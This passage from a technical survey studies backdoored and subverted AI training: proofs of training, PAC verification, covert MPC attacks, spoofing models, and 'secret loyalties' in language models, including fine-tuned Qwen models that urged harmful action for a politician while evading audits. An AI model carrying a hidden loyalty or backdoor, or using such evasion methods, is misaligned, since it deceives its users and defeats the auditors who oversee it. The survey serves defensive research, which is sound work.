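$$1 - 0.99^k .$$

Repeating a random 1 per cent of the steps has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of 300 false steps. In tests that spread undeclared data evenly over the run, the system detected amounts large enough for effective poisoning almost every time. But a single false step that replaced the whole model with a backdoored one would have a 99 per cent chance of not being repeated. If Snoogle recorded fingerprints of the weights it actually had before and after that step, the fingerprints would still match those of the neighbouring steps. A client worried about backdoors would have to repeat far more than 1 per cent of the steps, or rely on the false step looking suspicious.

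For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. These figures are for a version that relies on an obfuscated program running on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer, who controls that machine's memory and storage, can't alter or imitate this program. They call this an engineering assumption, and it gives much weaker support than a cryptographic proof would. The verifier also needs the complete starting state of the model.

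Even a truthful list of records may include poisoned ones. The bank can prevent this if it supplies the data, but otherwise somebody has to examine the records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The provider can later answer an auditor's questions about the data or weights without revealing either, but this helps only if the auditor knows what to ask.

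### Proving that the model is good enough

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, point out that a proof of execution says nothing about quality. Snoogle may have used skewed data, and even the right code and data can produce a poor model. They define PAC verification, in which the client tests the result against the standard of PAC learning. Client and provider can both draw labelled records from $\mathcal{D}$, and they exchange messages until the client accepts a model $h$ or rejects. There are two requirements:

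1. If the provider is honest, the client very probably accepts a model whose expected loss exceeds that of the best rule in $\mathcal{C}$ by at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Whatever a dishonest provider does, even with unlimited computing power, the client accepts a model that violates this bound only with small probability.

The client should need far fewer records, or a cheaper kind of data, than it would need to learn the model itself.

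If some rule in $\mathcal{C}$ makes no mistakes, the client only has to measure the error of $h$. With 60,000 records, the measured error is within half a percentage point of the true error with probability 90 per cent, however complicated the class is. But no rule predicts loan repayments perfectly. If Snoogle's model is wrong on 15 per cent of applications, that may be the best anyone can do, or it may be very poor. The bank needs evidence that no rule in the class does much better.

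Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues start with threshold rules, such as "approve if income is at least $t$". Snoogle can give the bank two incomes, $a \le b$, and claim that 7 per cent of applicants earn less than $a$ and would repay, while another 7 per cent earn at least $b$ and would default. If $t$ is at least $a$, the rule refuses everyone in the first group. If $t$ is below $a$, it is also below $b$, so the rule approves everyone in the second group. If the claim is true, every threshold is therefore wrong for at least 7 per cent of applicants.

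The bank can check the claim by estimating two percentages from its own records, so a dishonest provider can't overstate the best rule's error. When incomes vary continuously, an honest provider can always find two incomes that prove a lower bound of at least half that error.

For a class that combines many thresholds, a client with help needs roughly the square root of the number of records it would need to estimate the best possible error alone. Mutreja and a co-author (2022) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the client can't do better in general, because verifying a class of VC dimension $d$ takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ records. For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, that is about 1,000 records instead of a million, ignoring constants. But Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct a class for which verification takes almost as many records as learning.

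The provider can also save the client from needing special data. To learn functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, the honest provider requests labels for inputs it chooses, as the Goldreich–Levin algorithm does, while the client uses only random records. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives general tools for verifying further classes of yes-or-no functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) adds a protocol that works for any distribution of applicants. It covers rules that approve an applicant whose values fall into one of several separate boxes, such as a range of ages combined with a range of incomes. All of these classes are much simpler than a neural network.

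For large language models, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only a test score. The provider commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tailor the model to them. It then proves how well the committed model does on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. A bank that has the weights can measure the score without a proof, so the method mainly helps people who don't have them.

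A backdoored model can pass all of these checks, because they measure average performance, which the signature backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

### Who supplies the random numbers

Correct execution doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Garg and colleagues' proof shows only that training on $S$ with some $r$ produces $M$. This is also true of models with the random Fourier features backdoor, and of models backdoored by reordering genuine records, if the order comes from $r$. The proof also has to establish that $r$ was random, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested three ways to ensure this.

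The simplest approach is for the client to supply the random numbers. The bank waits until Snoogle has committed to the code and data, then sends a seed from which an agreed generator computes $r$. This protects the bank, but a regulator may not trust the bank to choose the seed honestly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead draws its batches from a shared public seed. However, its proof starts from a committed model, and committing to a model doesn't remove a backdoor that is already in it.

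The provider can instead prove that it sampled $r$ properly. Looking at $r$ isn't enough, since a fair draw can produce any string, so the proof has to cover how $r$ came about. For instance, Snoogle can commit to a secret string $a$, after which the bank sends a random string $b$. Snoogle computes

$$r = a \oplus b ,$$

where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $a$ for which $b$ has a 1. It then proves in zero knowledge that it trained with this $r$. Because Snoogle had to fix $a$ first, $r$ is random if $b$ is, and the bank never learns it.

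Several servers can also flip the coins jointly. Each commits to a random string, all of them reveal their strings, and $r$ combines them in the same way. One honest server is enough to make $r$ random, provided that every server reveals its string. But the last server to reveal can compute $r$ first and withhold its string if $r$ is unfavorable. If the others start again each time, $t$ refusals give it $t+1$ draws. This hardly helps it plant a backdoor that needs about $2^{100}$ draws, but a thousand refusals would be enough to make a keyed function of $r$ reveal ten chosen bits. The servers therefore need a rule for what happens after a refusal.

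Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, avoid the question for convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Their provider proves that the model is close to the mathematically optimal one, however it got there. A standard inequality shows why such a check can be cheap. If the loss $L$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, then any weights $\theta$ satisfy

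$$\|\theta - \theta^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}{\mu} ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the optimum. With a gradient of size 0.001 and $\mu = 0.1$, the model is within 0.01 of the optimum, whatever random numbers Snoogle used. The size of the statement that Tan and colleagues prove doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But training a neural network isn't a convex problem. In the Fourier backdoor, fitting the output weights can be convex, but Snoogle tampers with the first layer, which it draws before that fitting begins.

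### Splitting the work among several providers

The bank could also divide the training among several companies. In secure multiparty computation, each server holds a share of every number that looks meaningless on its own, and the servers train a model together without any of them seeing the data. Many such protocols are only passively secure, which means their guarantees hold only if every server follows the instructions. Developers choose them because protection against active cheating takes more computation and communication. A common defence is that a well-known company wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating.

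Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, show that a dishonest server can tamper with training at almost no risk of being caught. In nearly all passively secure protocols, the server can add an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication, without seeing the numbers involved. The researchers use such errors to corrupt a model's decisions or make it leak exact training records, and test these attacks in simulations on several kinds of models and data. Checking the model's accuracy afterwards doesn't reveal the cheating.

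A bank that relies on several servers therefore needs a protocol that is secure against servers that actively cheat, including during the joint coin flips. Even such a protocol protects only the execution of the agreed algorithm.

### When the provider chooses the algorithm

All of this helps a bank that buys only computing power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open the harder case, in which the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise and Snoogle decides how to train the model. Snoogle could publish its training code and prove that it ran that code correctly, but the proof would not rule out a malicious loss function in the code.

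An honest provider may also be unwilling to publish its method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally don't hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let the provider keep its specification private and prove only selected facts about the run, such as how much computing power it used. This could help enforce a legal limit on computing power, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the secret specification includes a backdoor.

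PAC verification still works here, because the bank has to agree only on the model class and the data source, and Snoogle can learn the model any way it likes. But it protects only average accuracy. To protect itself on applications that Snoogle's customers craft, the bank would have to read the code and decide whether each unfamiliar step is good practice or sabotage. The bank hired Snoogle because it lacks the expertise to judge this.

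## What a general definition of subverted training would need

A proof that Snoogle ran the agreed code doesn't help a bank much if the bank let Snoogle choose the code. Each definition so far has a similar gap because it fixes some features of the situation in advance. If we write the definitions as versions of one game, we can compare their gaps and test whether a single definition could cover every kind of subverted training.

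### One game with six slots

The game has six slots to fill before anyone plays:

1. The reference is a class $\mathcal{R}$ of honest training algorithms. It can contain one algorithm, several, or every algorithm whose models reach a required quality.
2. The permitted alterations form a class $\mathcal{A}$ of subverted algorithms. If Snoogle controls only the random numbers, every algorithm in $\mathcal{A}$ runs the honest code.
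3. The goal $G$ is what Snoogle wants to achieve with the delivered model.
4. The auditor has a certain kind of access, a number of models and fresh records to examine, and a limit on computing power.
5. The baseline is the success rate that Snoogle has to beat. It can belong to an outsider who has the model but no key, or to someone who pursues the same goal with an honest model.
6. The processing $\Pi$ is whatever the client does to the model before relying on it, such as compressing it, training it further or cleaning it.

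Snoogle picks an algorithm $\tilde{T}$ from $\mathcal{A}$. To measure detection, a coin toss decides whether the auditor receives models from $\tilde{T}$ or from an honest algorithm $T$, and the auditor guesses which. To measure harm, the client applies $\Pi$ to a model from $\tilde{T}$, and Snoogle tries to reach $G$ with whatever key $k$ it kept. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{Det}(\tilde{T}) = \min_{T\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{A}\;\big|\Pr[A(T)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{T})=1]\big| ,$$

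$$\mathrm{Gain}(\tilde{T}) = \Pr[\text{Snoogle reaches } G \text{ using } k] - \Pr[\text{baseline reaches } G] ,$$

where $A$ ranges over the permitted auditors. Training is secure if every $\tilde{T}$ in $\mathcal{A}$ has either $\mathrm{Det}\ge\beta$ or $\mathrm{Gain}\le\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.9$, any subversion that raises Snoogle's chance of success by more than one percentage point must be easy to detect. A backdoor construction refutes security by exhibiting a $\tilde{T}$ with low Det and high Gain. Proofs of training defend by shrinking $\mathcal{A}$, and mitigators defend by choosing a $\Pi$ that lowers Gain.

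The order of the minimum and the maximum matters when $\mathcal{R}$ contains several algorithms. With the order as written, the auditor can choose a test after learning which honest algorithm Snoogle claims to have used. If Snoogle doesn't have to name one, the auditor needs a single test that works against all of $\mathcal{R}$, which can be much harder.

Changing one slot can also reverse a result. If Snoogle can alter only the training data, Kaneko shows, under certain assumptions, that a client can recover the trigger rule from about

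$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labelled examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the possible rules. Wrong labels on a quarter of the examples only quadruple this number. If Snoogle can write the weights directly, the bound no longer applies.

The table shows how the earlier definitions fill the slots. The last row is from *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021), which considers a model that fits its training data but may be useless on other data.

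| Definition | Reference | Provider may alter | Goal | Auditor | Baseline | Later processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm substitution (Bellare and colleagues) | One published routine | The encryption routine | Tell which routine is running | Efficient; has users' keys | Blind guessing | None |
| Watermark (Adi and colleagues) | None | The training | Fixed wrong answers | None | None | Removal attempts |
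| Differential privacy | Same algorithm, one record changed | Any code within the bound | Learn about one record | None | The changed dataset | Any that doesn't reuse the data |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | One named algorithm | The training, or only its random numbers | Flip a decision with a small change | Efficient; queries or weights | None, except for non-replicability | Gradient descent, as a separate property |
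| Bogdanov and colleagues | One algorithm with a frozen random layer | That layer's random numbers | Colliding inputs | Unlimited; has weights | Efficient outsider with the model | None |
| Christiano and colleagues | One function the attacker picks | A few of its answers | Change the answer to a random input | Has the function and the input | None | None |
| Poisoning test (Pichler and colleagues) | Clean data | A share of the records | None | Unlimited | None | None |
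| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Any accurate model | The whole model | Anything | Accuracy test only | A canonical model | The mitigator |
| PAC verification (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues) | Best model in a class | Everything | Pass off a poor model | Few labelled records | None | None |
| Moitra and colleagues | A perfectly accurate model | Everything | Be wrong on new inputs | Efficient; has the model, no new records | The accurate model | None |

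Kalavasis and colleagues keep most of the 2022 definition but change the reference to obfuscated models. Choudhary and colleagues also keep most of it but use models with noisy weights as the reference. The least-privilege principle has no row because it involves no provider. Most rows have "None" in at least one of the last two columns, which means the definition leaves out what someone could achieve without the subversion, what happens when the client modifies the model, or, in three cases, both.

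### A model that is right only on its training data

Moitra and colleagues use the example of a drug company to introduce what they call spoofing. The company runs a large trial of two drugs and publishes the data with a model that recommends one or the other. The model fits every patient in the trial, but the company designed it to give wrong advice to later patients from one subpopulation, and sells those patients a third drug. Nobody else can afford to repeat the trial.

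A training algorithm strongly spoofs a function $f$ if its model always agrees with $f$ on the training records and, with equal probability, either agrees with $f$ on every other input too or agrees on only half of all inputs, as random guessing would. The definition also requires that no efficient auditor with the records and the full model can tell which case occurred with accuracy above $2/3$. The auditor can check whether an input is valid but can't generate new valid ones.

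Moitra and colleagues prove that strong spoofing is possible if both indistinguishability obfuscation and unique signatures exist. In a unique signature scheme, each message has exactly one valid signature.

1. Each valid input contains a random string $x$, a public verification key, a list of hash functions and a signature on each hash of $x$. The correct answer to every valid input is 1. Anyone can check the signatures, but making a new valid input takes the signing key.
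2. The provider, who doesn't have the signing key, receives some valid inputs and tosses a coin. On heads, it writes a program that answers 1 to every valid input. On tails, the program answers 1 to the training inputs and enough others to make up half of all valid inputs, and 0 to the rest. The provider obfuscates the program and publishes it.
3. The proof changes both programs in small steps. Each step makes them reject all inputs that contain the signature on one particular hash value, which no training input contains.
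4. An auditor who noticed a step could forge that signature. To find its $j$-th bit, write a program that rejects those inputs only if the bit is 0. The program reads the bit from the input, so its author doesn't need to know the signature. If the bit is 0, it matches the program after the step, and otherwise the one before. The auditor's reaction reveals which.
5. After the last step, both programs answer 1 to the training inputs and reject everything else. They now compute the same function, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. Since no step was noticeable, the original programs are indistinguishable too.

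With 1,000 training records, the proof uses 12-bit hashes, which have 4,096 possible values. The hash of a new string matches a training hash with probability at most $1{,}000/4{,}096$, just under a quarter. If $x$ has 128 bits and there are 128 independent hash functions, a new string matches under all of them with probability below $4^{-128}$. There are only $2^{128}$ possible strings, so almost certainly every new one is rejected.

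A second theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but the provider must have more computing time than the auditor. The correct labels are bits of a string that the provider can compute but that looks random to anyone limited to the auditor's computing time. The provider copies the bits that the training records use, and either copies the rest or fills them in at random. Without assumptions, some restriction on the auditor is unavoidable, because if every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory were also solvable in polynomial time (P = PSPACE), an efficient auditor could check the model against the whole distribution.

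In the general game, this attack has no key and no trigger, and the reference is only a quality requirement. The attack is possible because the auditor has no fresh records. A model that is right half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 new records all right. But if the model were wrong for only one patient in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 new patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error.

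The threshold of $2/3$ is also lenient. An auditor might judge each model correctly only 66 per cent of the time, whether the model is good or bad. Given 51 independent models that are either all good or all bad, that auditor could go with the majority of the 51 judgments and be right about 99 per cent of the time.

Even the accurate program in this construction is obfuscated, so a client could object to using it as the reference, as with other obfuscated models. Because every correct answer is 1, a client could also discard the model and always answer 1. Mitigation is therefore trivial even though detection is infeasible, and a definition that measured only detection would make the client seem defenseless.

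### A defensible choice made for a bad reason

Suppose Snoogle decides how to train the loan model and faces ten yes-or-no choices that an expert could defend either way, such as whether to round incomes or drop old records. These give 1,024 honest algorithms. Snoogle runs them all and delivers a model that approves seven particular borderline applicants. If each model approves each of the seven with probability one half, independently, the chance that at least one approves them all is

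$$1-(1-2^{-7})^{1024} \approx 0.9997 .$$

Snoogle can publish the code, justify every choice in it and prove that it ran correctly. If Train is the algorithm Snoogle chose, there is nothing to detect under the 2022 definition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues would still count this as a backdoor, because Snoogle adversarially picked one of many accurate models.

Putting every defensible algorithm into $\mathcal{R}$ makes matters worse, because Det is a minimum over $\mathcal{R}$ and each addition can lower it but never raise it. The reference algorithms for the white-box backdoors (random features, obfuscated models and noisy weights) are all defensible. Including them in $\mathcal{R}$ can let the backdoors go undetected, but excluding them makes providers who use them innocently look malicious.

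The reference could instead be what the client authorised. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise an AI system's behaviour. This definition fits a bank that can specify what it wants and record every change. However, Snoogle could still get approval for a method whose purpose the bank doesn't understand. Two identical models can also differ in whether anyone authorised them, so an auditor needs the records as well as the weights.

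### Loyalty without a trigger

A provider may want a model that consistently works in someone's favour. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls such a model secretly loyal if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and the people who operate, audit or use it don't know. This actor, the principal, might be a government, a company or one of its executives. Some secretly loyal models act only when given a password, and then take one fixed action. At the other extreme, the model looks for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation and chooses its own methods.

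*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the attacker in the broad case specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to the model. There may be no trigger to reconstruct and no key for Snoogle to keep. An outsider without the key is then a useless baseline, and we have to compare the model with an honest one. Let $u(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, measure how much the answer $y$ to input $x$ benefits the principal. The gain is

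$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[u(x,\tilde{M}(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[u(x,M(x))\big] ,$$

averaged over ordinary inputs and over training runs.

If an auditor can compute $u$ efficiently, no loyalty with a noticeable $\Delta$ meets the 2022 definition of undetectability. The auditor draws an input $x$, obtains the model's answer $y$ and reports "subverted" with probability $u(x,y)$. Its advantage is exactly $|\Delta|$. Suppose the loan model approves 52 per cent of applicants from a favoured employer, and an honest model would approve 50 per cent. One query gives an advantage of 0.02, and with 10,000 independent queries the auditor is right about 98 per cent of the time.

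The definition covers every efficient auditor, including one who happens to suspect the right employer, but in practice the bank has only its own staff, who may not know whom to test for. *How Secret Loyalty Differs* argues that a defender can at least list the plausible principals, unlike the possible passwords, although testing each principal thoroughly takes a lot of work. A model that acts only in rare, important situations would also have a tiny $\Delta$ on ordinary inputs.

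In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with narrow loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of a particular politician. The models gave this encouragement in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, but in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the activating condition and at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

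Auditors received increasing amounts of information. Using five standard techniques, they found nothing until they knew the politician's name, even when they knew the activating condition. Once they had the name, they exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts by questioning the three models directly. Each combination of model, technique and information level had only 30 attempts, so finding nothing is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent. The results still fit the argument about $\Delta$, since detection improved once auditors knew the principal.

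Comparing the loyal models with honest ones was just as important. When an automated auditor had all the information, the smallest loyal model showed loyal behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 audits, but the original model of the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent. Without the original for comparison, the 40 per cent would have looked like clear evidence of tampering.

The useful reference is a model fine-tuned honestly for the same purpose, rather than the original model, because harmless fine-tuning changes models too. On ordinary conversations, the loyal 7-billion-parameter model's predictions differed from the original's by about 0.0043 nats (a unit of information) per token, or word fragment. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 4.3 nats, which makes ordinary text from the original about 70 times more likely under the original than under the loyal model. An auditor with both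 models could therefore easily see that someone had changed the original.

Models can also favour someone without any known tampering. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces language models' preferences between countries to the later stages of training. *Value Leakage* (2026) compares models' answers about their own developer with their answers about other companies. Google's Gemini models showed a bias against Google in one test, and much of the bias in Claude models came with a warning about a possible conflict of interest. In another test, models rarely mentioned any possible bias.

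This variation limits what an auditor can prove from one model. Suppose the rate at which honest models approve the favoured employer's applicants varies from run to run with a standard deviation of three percentage points. An auditor who knows this and tests only one model can detect a deliberate two-point shift only about 63 per cent of the time, however many queries it makes.

Researchers also disagree on whether intent belongs in the definition. The research agenda requires it, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* requires only an undisclosed tendency to advance a specific actor's interests. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which xAI called unintended. If xAI is right, Grok 4 could count as loyal only under the second definition. The general game measures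 only effects, which is enough for a client deciding whether to use a model, but a court would also want to know about intent.

### Bad luck and selective delivery

Honest training can produce a bad model by chance. Suppose one honest run in 200 yields a model that treats one postcode unfairly. If Snoogle has 1,000 clients, about five of them will receive such a model, and each of these models could have exactly the same weights as a sabotaged one. Testing a single model therefore cannot establish that its provider cheated. But if 20 clients received such a model, the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in a million.

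The baseline also distinguishes chance flaws from subversion. If a flaw arises by chance, Snoogle knows nothing about it that an outsider with the model couldn't discover, so its Gain over that outsider is zero. The bank still has an unfair model, however, so it also needs a quality standard that applies regardless of who is at fault.

A dishonest provider could repeat honest training until it gets a model with this flaw, then deliver that model. With 1,000 runs, Snoogle would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding one. It would also have a valid proof for that run, made with random numbers that it drew honestly. The class $\mathcal{A}$ must therefore include the choice of which run to deliver, even when Snoogle can't alter anything within a run. If the bank supplies the random numbers after Snoogle has committed to its code, Snoogle has only one run to deliver.

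### Problems that remain open

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked in 2022 which other popular training algorithms allow undetectable backdoors, and later work has partly answered this. Bogdanov and colleagues covered deep networks with a frozen random first layer, while Choudhary and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues attacked more ordinary image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees. None of them proves that a backdoor is undetectable relative to ordinary training in which every layer changes. It also seems unsettled whether the white-box backdoors from 2022 survive further training.

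The case in which the provider supplies the expertise has seen the least progress. One approach would limit how much the provider can gain by choosing. Suppose that every algorithm in $\mathcal{R}$, run with fresh random numbers, reaches the goal $G$ with probability at most $p$. A provider who tries them all before choosing succeeds with probability at most

$$|\mathcal{R}|\cdot p .$$

With 1,024 algorithms and $p = 10^{-6}$, this probability is about 0.1 per cent. If the provider must commit to one algorithm before receiving the random numbers, it is one in a million. A solution would need a class of algorithms broad enough for experts to train competitive models, and a proof that $p$ is small for a stated goal. Finding the proof is the hard part, because $p$ depends on the client's data and a published algorithm may contain a trick that nobody has noticed.

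Attacks with goals other than causing wrong classifications or leaking data need their own definitions. Bogdanov and colleagues ask what other forms of control a provider could have. Christiano and colleagues suggest extending their game to numerical outputs by requiring that the mean squared difference between the backdoored function and the original be small, but that the two functions' outputs on the trigger differ by at least 1. Written answers have no equally natural measure of distance, and a test designed for one kind of harm can miss another.

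In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the hidden bias was a preference for owls or for Fanta. An automated auditing tool's standard scoring covered 38 aspects of behaviour, but none gave credit for finding a harmless preference, so the researchers replaced the scoring. A solution would consist of a measurable $u$ that captures the principal's interests across many situations, and then either a backdoor that raises $u$ undetectably or a proof that no such backdoor exists.

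Training now has several stages, often run by different parties, and security must hold across all of them. Attackers can bound the overall detection advantage by adding the bounds for each stage. If a subverted pre-training stage has detection advantage $\varepsilon_1$, and fine-tuning and distillation (training a new model on an old one's outputs) add $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$, then an efficient auditor who examines the final model has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$, provided each bound still holds when the auditor runs the remaining stages. Defenders have no similar rule for combining the security of individual stages. For example, an attacker can hide a random string $a$ in the first stage and $b = a \oplus m$ in the second. Each string alone looks random and carries no information about the message $m$, but together they reveal it. The research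 agenda warns of attacks that split poisoned data between stages in a similar way.

Distillation doesn't reliably remove a hidden preference. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs*, a model that "loves owls" can pass this preference to a student model through sequences of numbers, although that experiment needed the two models to share a base model. A later attack, Phantom Transfer, works across model families. Training GPT-4.1 on answers from a pro-British Gemma 3 model made it more favourable to the United Kingdom, even after researchers had removed all overt references to the country. Neither rewriting every answer nor giving a filter a precise description of the attack prevented this shift. Favouring a country is much simpler than planning on someone's behalf, but the result shows that inspecting visible content is not a complete check between stages. A solution would state what each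 stage must guarantee, and prove that the guarantees combine even if one provider controls several stages and carries a key between them.

Most of the theorems describe what happens as models grow, and say little about any particular size. The spoofing proof shows how much can be lost. With 1,000 records and 128-bit strings, the hash functions alone take up about 135 million bits of every input. By the counts in the proof, turning a successful auditor into a signature forger takes about $2^{85}$ runs of the auditor. If forging a signature takes $2^{128}$ steps, the proof guarantees only that the auditor needs about

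$$2^{128-85} = 2^{43}$$

steps, or nine trillion, which an ordinary computer can perform. Nobody has shown that such an auditor exists, and a tighter proof might give a much better figure.

Backdoors for real networks have similar gaps. Collins and colleagues tested theirs at sizes with no established cryptographic strength, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact total variation distance at practical sizes to future work. A solution would resemble the tables of recommended key lengths for encryption. For a given network, number format and number of models, it would bound the advantage of any auditor limited to, say, $2^{80}$ operations.

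The auditors in the table examine a model or an input, but a real auditor might be present during training. Christiano and colleagues call for versions of their game in which the defender knows more about how the attacker built the function. They also ask whether functions computed by shallow circuits are efficiently defendable even though, under a standard assumption, nobody can learn them efficiently. This question still seems to be open. A positive answer would show that examining a realistic kind of function can succeed where retraining can't.

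In experiments, access to training data already helps auditors. Lamerton and Roger asked a small language model to rate random samples of training conversations, and it identified poisoned ones that auditors had not suspected after questioning the finished models. Its precision fell as they diluted the poison to about 3 per cent of the data, but the models still acquired the loyalty. Auditors' tools are also vulnerable. Bowers and colleagues (2026), cited in the research agenda, needed only 32 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content. A solution would let the auditor inspect intermediate models, replace random numbers or insert records during the run. It would also include a proof of how many such interventions are enough to make every harmful $\tilde{T}$ detectable with much less computation than retraining.

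### Whether to look for one definition at all

There is a good case for giving up on a general definition. Cryptographers define security separately for encryption, signatures and commitments, and these definitions became useful because they were specific enough to support proofs. Differential privacy also succeeded by being specific, since it limits only what a model reveals about one record. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) studies backdoors within PAC learning and finds that a single quantity, which it calls memorization capacity, determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable in its threat model. This quantity depends on the data, the class of models and the changes an attacker may make to inputs. A game with six empty slots yields no such result. A vendor could also fill the slots with a weak attacker and an unimportant goal, then claim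 that a model is "secure against subverted training".

Separate definitions also have drawbacks, because a model can satisfy several of them and still be dangerous. For example, it can keep every training record private but contain a backdoor, or have no backdoor but favour its maker. Lists of goals go out of date as new goals are recognised. Definitions of backdoors were already years old in January 2026, when Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* presented its ideas about secret loyalties as a rough research note.

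The general game works better as a checklist for writing theorems than as something to prove theorems about. Two groups can compare results about different goals if both state the reference, the baseline and the processing they assume. For instance, Bogdanov and colleagues compared the Fourier backdoor's owner with an outsider and showed that the backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, which nobody could have learned from the 2022 definition alone.

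A single definition covers every goal if the client fixes the algorithm, the records, the random numbers and the arithmetic. Only one model is correct in that case, so the definition can simply require the provider to deliver it. But the client must then know that the algorithm itself is safe.
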